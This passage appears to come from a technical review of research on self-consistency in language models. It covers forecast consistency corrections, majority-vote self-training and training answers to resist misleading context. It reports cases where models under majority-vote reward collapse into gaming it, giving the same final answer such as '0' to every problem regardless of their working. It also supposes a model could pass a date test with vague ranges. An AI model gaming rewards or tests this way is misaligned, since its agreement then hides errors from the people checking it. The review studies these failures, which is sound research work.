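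|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violations | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase violations | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Conditional violations | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| Average over ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Correcting for negation almost eliminated negation violations, but it doubled conditional violations and made the forecasts less accurate. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together also reduced accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.202.

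The paper concludes that these corrections don't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. That is fair overall, but the expected-evidence version reduced the average violation on all ten checks and slightly improved the Brier score. The paraphrase version also slightly improved accuracy.

Averaging may explain those gains. When a program adjusts two forecasts for the same event to make them consistent, it takes a kind of average of them, and averaging noisy estimates usually reduces random error. The negated questions may have hurt because the model forecasts them badly, so averaging adds those errors to the original forecast. The benefit would then depend on the quality of the extra forecasts, since making a good forecast consistent with a bad one can make it less accurate.

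The same could happen with dated questions, since a program that forces two conflicting answers to match may keep the wrong one.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Majority-vote training changes the model by rewarding resampling agreement, which was previously used as a signal of correctness. For each question, a program samples multiple answers, often 16 to 64, and treats the most common one as correct. It gives every answer that matches it a reward of 1 and the rest 0, then adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely.

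*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose that on 70 of 100 questions, a model gives the right answer 80% of the time. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 62%. If training makes it always give its most likely answer to each question, accuracy rises to 70%.

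The training makes the model more accurate but its mistakes much harder to detect. Before training, the model agreed with itself 80% of the time on the first group and 50% on the second, so resampling could distinguish the two groups. After training, it agrees with itself 100% of the time on every question, so resampling can no longer distinguish them, and all 30 wrong answers have become self-consistent errors.

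This example assumes that training on one question doesn't affect the model's answers to the others. In practice it does, sometimes improving them and sometimes making them worse.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on others. At its best, majority-vote training roughly doubled the model's original accuracy on all three sets, and on two of them it essentially matched the peak accuracy of training with the correct answers.

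The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder competition problems. Accuracy on the test problems peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained with correct answers kept improving. Agreement among the model's answers jumped when accuracy collapsed, because the model had started writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. This earns the full reward because identical answers always match the majority.

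*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which the model gave "0" as its final answer even when its working was correct. A version that also used rephrased questions stayed stable on one dataset but still collapsed on another. Requiring agreement across wordings doesn't remove the problem, because a model that always answers "0" is also consistent across paraphrases. A model rewarded for passing the temporal tests could learn similar shortcuts. For example, it could pass the reversal test by dating every fact to "between 1900 and 2026", which includes almost any year a user might ask about.

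A less dramatic failure is that accuracy stops improving. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The share of answers that matched the majority rose much faster when they rewarded matching the majority than when they rewarded correct answers, which would have looked like steady progress to anyone tracking only agreement. But according to *From the Inside Out* (2026), accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its limit, at around step 125.

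### Preventing the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse:

- Stop training when accuracy peaks on a small labeled set. Holding back 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems, was enough.
- Take the majority answers from the original model and keep them fixed. This gave similar accuracy and made training more stable.
- Train only on the easiest third of the problems. A program can select these without labels by choosing the ones with the strongest majorities.

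However, when a strong majority of answers already agree, such as 31 of 32, there is little left to reinforce. On competition problems, *Hi-TTRL* (2026) found that strong agreement gave reliable labels but weak training signals. When agreement was weak, the labels were unreliable and strongly reinforced wrong answers. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of problems with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the labels are least reliable on the problems where a model has the most to learn.

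A wrong answer is hard to reverse once it becomes the majority answer. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often the majority answer to each question changes during training. When changes become rare, the model may be settling on the right answer or locking in a wrong one. If the right answer disappears from the samples, training has no correct answer to reward. Researchers have proposed several safeguards, such as filtering out uncertain majorities, but the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

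The effect also depends on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models trained with rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Qwen, which had seen a lot of mathematics and science in its original training, improved on new problems in those subjects. Llama quickly reached a high reward but learned little that carried over. Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety doesn't explain the difference. Whether a model's reasoning steps supported its final answer was a better predictor of improvement on new problems. Training Llama on worked reasoning first made the later training effective.

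### Why wrong majorities often do little harm

It's surprising that majority-vote training works at all if it reinforces the answers a model already gives most often. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step combines the adjustments from many questions, 256 in this study, and applies them together. In the paper's measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong majority on one question therefore does little damage by itself. The damage depends on whether the errors on different questions push the model in the same direction.

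They tested this by corrupting correct labels in two ways and comparing the resulting adjustments to the model with the adjustment from the true labels. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 if two adjustments point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When they flipped 20% of the labels at random, the cosine stayed at about 1. When they instead flipped 20% by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers correct, it fell to 0.29. Flipping 30% by the same rule lowered it to −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the truth.

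The errors of real majority votes behaved like the random flips. After 20 training steps on other problems, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was correct on 13 of the 66 hardest test problems on which it had been wrong. Resampling alone would produce about a third as many, so the model improved on problems it hadn't trained on.

But matching the direction at each step didn't produce the same final result. On 500 test problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 and 26.2 points, respectively. Majority-vote training thus mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

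Wilson and colleagues also disagree with the advice to fix the labels in advance. They found that the original model's votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the adjustment that correct answers would have. Shafayat's group compared final accuracy, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Fixed labels may both slow learning and prevent the collapse.

This explanation suggests that majority-vote training could be a poor fit for questions about time. The experiments were mostly on mathematics, where errors seem to be specific to each problem. Present bias is different because one habit, naming whoever holds the post now, produces wrong answers to many questions, much like the rule about answer length. If a model has this habit, its wrong majorities could reinforce one another. This is an inference, since none of these experiments used dated questions.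 But the earlier fine-tuning for temporal referential consistency is a reason for caution, because it mostly added agreement on wrong answers even though it used correct ones.

### Making answers resist pressure

Another goal is to make a model keep its answer when the surrounding text is misleading. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then asked each question again after showing the model made-up replies, attributed to several other AI agents, that all gave the same plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

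So a model can give the right answer 30 times and still change it under pressure. But how far accuracy drops depends heavily on the setup. In the paper's later experiments, unanimous wrong replies lowered the same model's accuracy only to between 62% and 81%, depending on the group of questions.

To predict which answers would hold up, Xu and colleagues asked the model about related facts. For example, it always named Belfast as the starting point of a railroad in Waldo County, Maine, but when asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. Let p₀ be how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ how often it answers each of m related questions correctly. The score is

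p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

If the model always gets the main question right and gets four related ones right 100%, 100%, 80% and 20% of the time, the score is 0.63.

The researchers compared the 35% of answers with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, using only questions that the model had answered correctly every time. Across four models, pressure from other agents' replies reduced accuracy by 11 to 19% in the high group and 23 to 29% in the low group. The high group also contained better-known and easier facts, which may explain part of the difference.

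A live system can't compute this score, because every term in the formula requires a known correct answer. A developer could measure agreement among the related answers instead of correctness, but the study didn't test that. The study also started from right answers, so it can show which of them are fragile but can't show whether a stable answer is likely to be right.

The training experiment also relied on known answers. Xu and colleagues took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had got wrong and taught it the correct answers with 10,000 paraphrased questions. They then froze one copy of the model and trained another to match its answers, even when related or irrelevant text came before the question.

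The result was 93.0% accuracy without pressure and 60.6% with it. Two simpler training methods gave 92.4% and 85.4% without pressure, but only 30.9% and 33.4% with it. The paper describes this as a reduction in brittleness of about 30%, which matches the gain of 27 to 30 percentage points in accuracy under pressure. The drop in accuracy caused by pressure was 38 to 47% smaller than with the simpler methods.

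The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the model trained with the new method had already been trained with one of the simpler methods, so it received more training overall. Some of the other scores are also strange. Training on 100 facts apparently raised the model's MMLU score by 7 to 10 points, which suggests a problem with how the researchers measured it before or after training.

Another method, which required no training, was to ask the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn. For the low-scoring group of Qwen3-30B's answers, this reduced the drop under pressure from 28.8% to 16.0%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had less consistent effects and sometimes made the drop larger.

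The stability training reinforced correct answers because the researchers had supplied them. If a model names Nawaz Sharif for 1995, the same procedure could make it more likely to keep giving that wrong name. It could also make a model less likely to accept a correction. If a user pastes a news report saying that Imran Khan lost office in April 2022, the model should change its answer about 2023. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could be misused to make models resist corrective evidence, and they excluded facts that change over time from their experiments.
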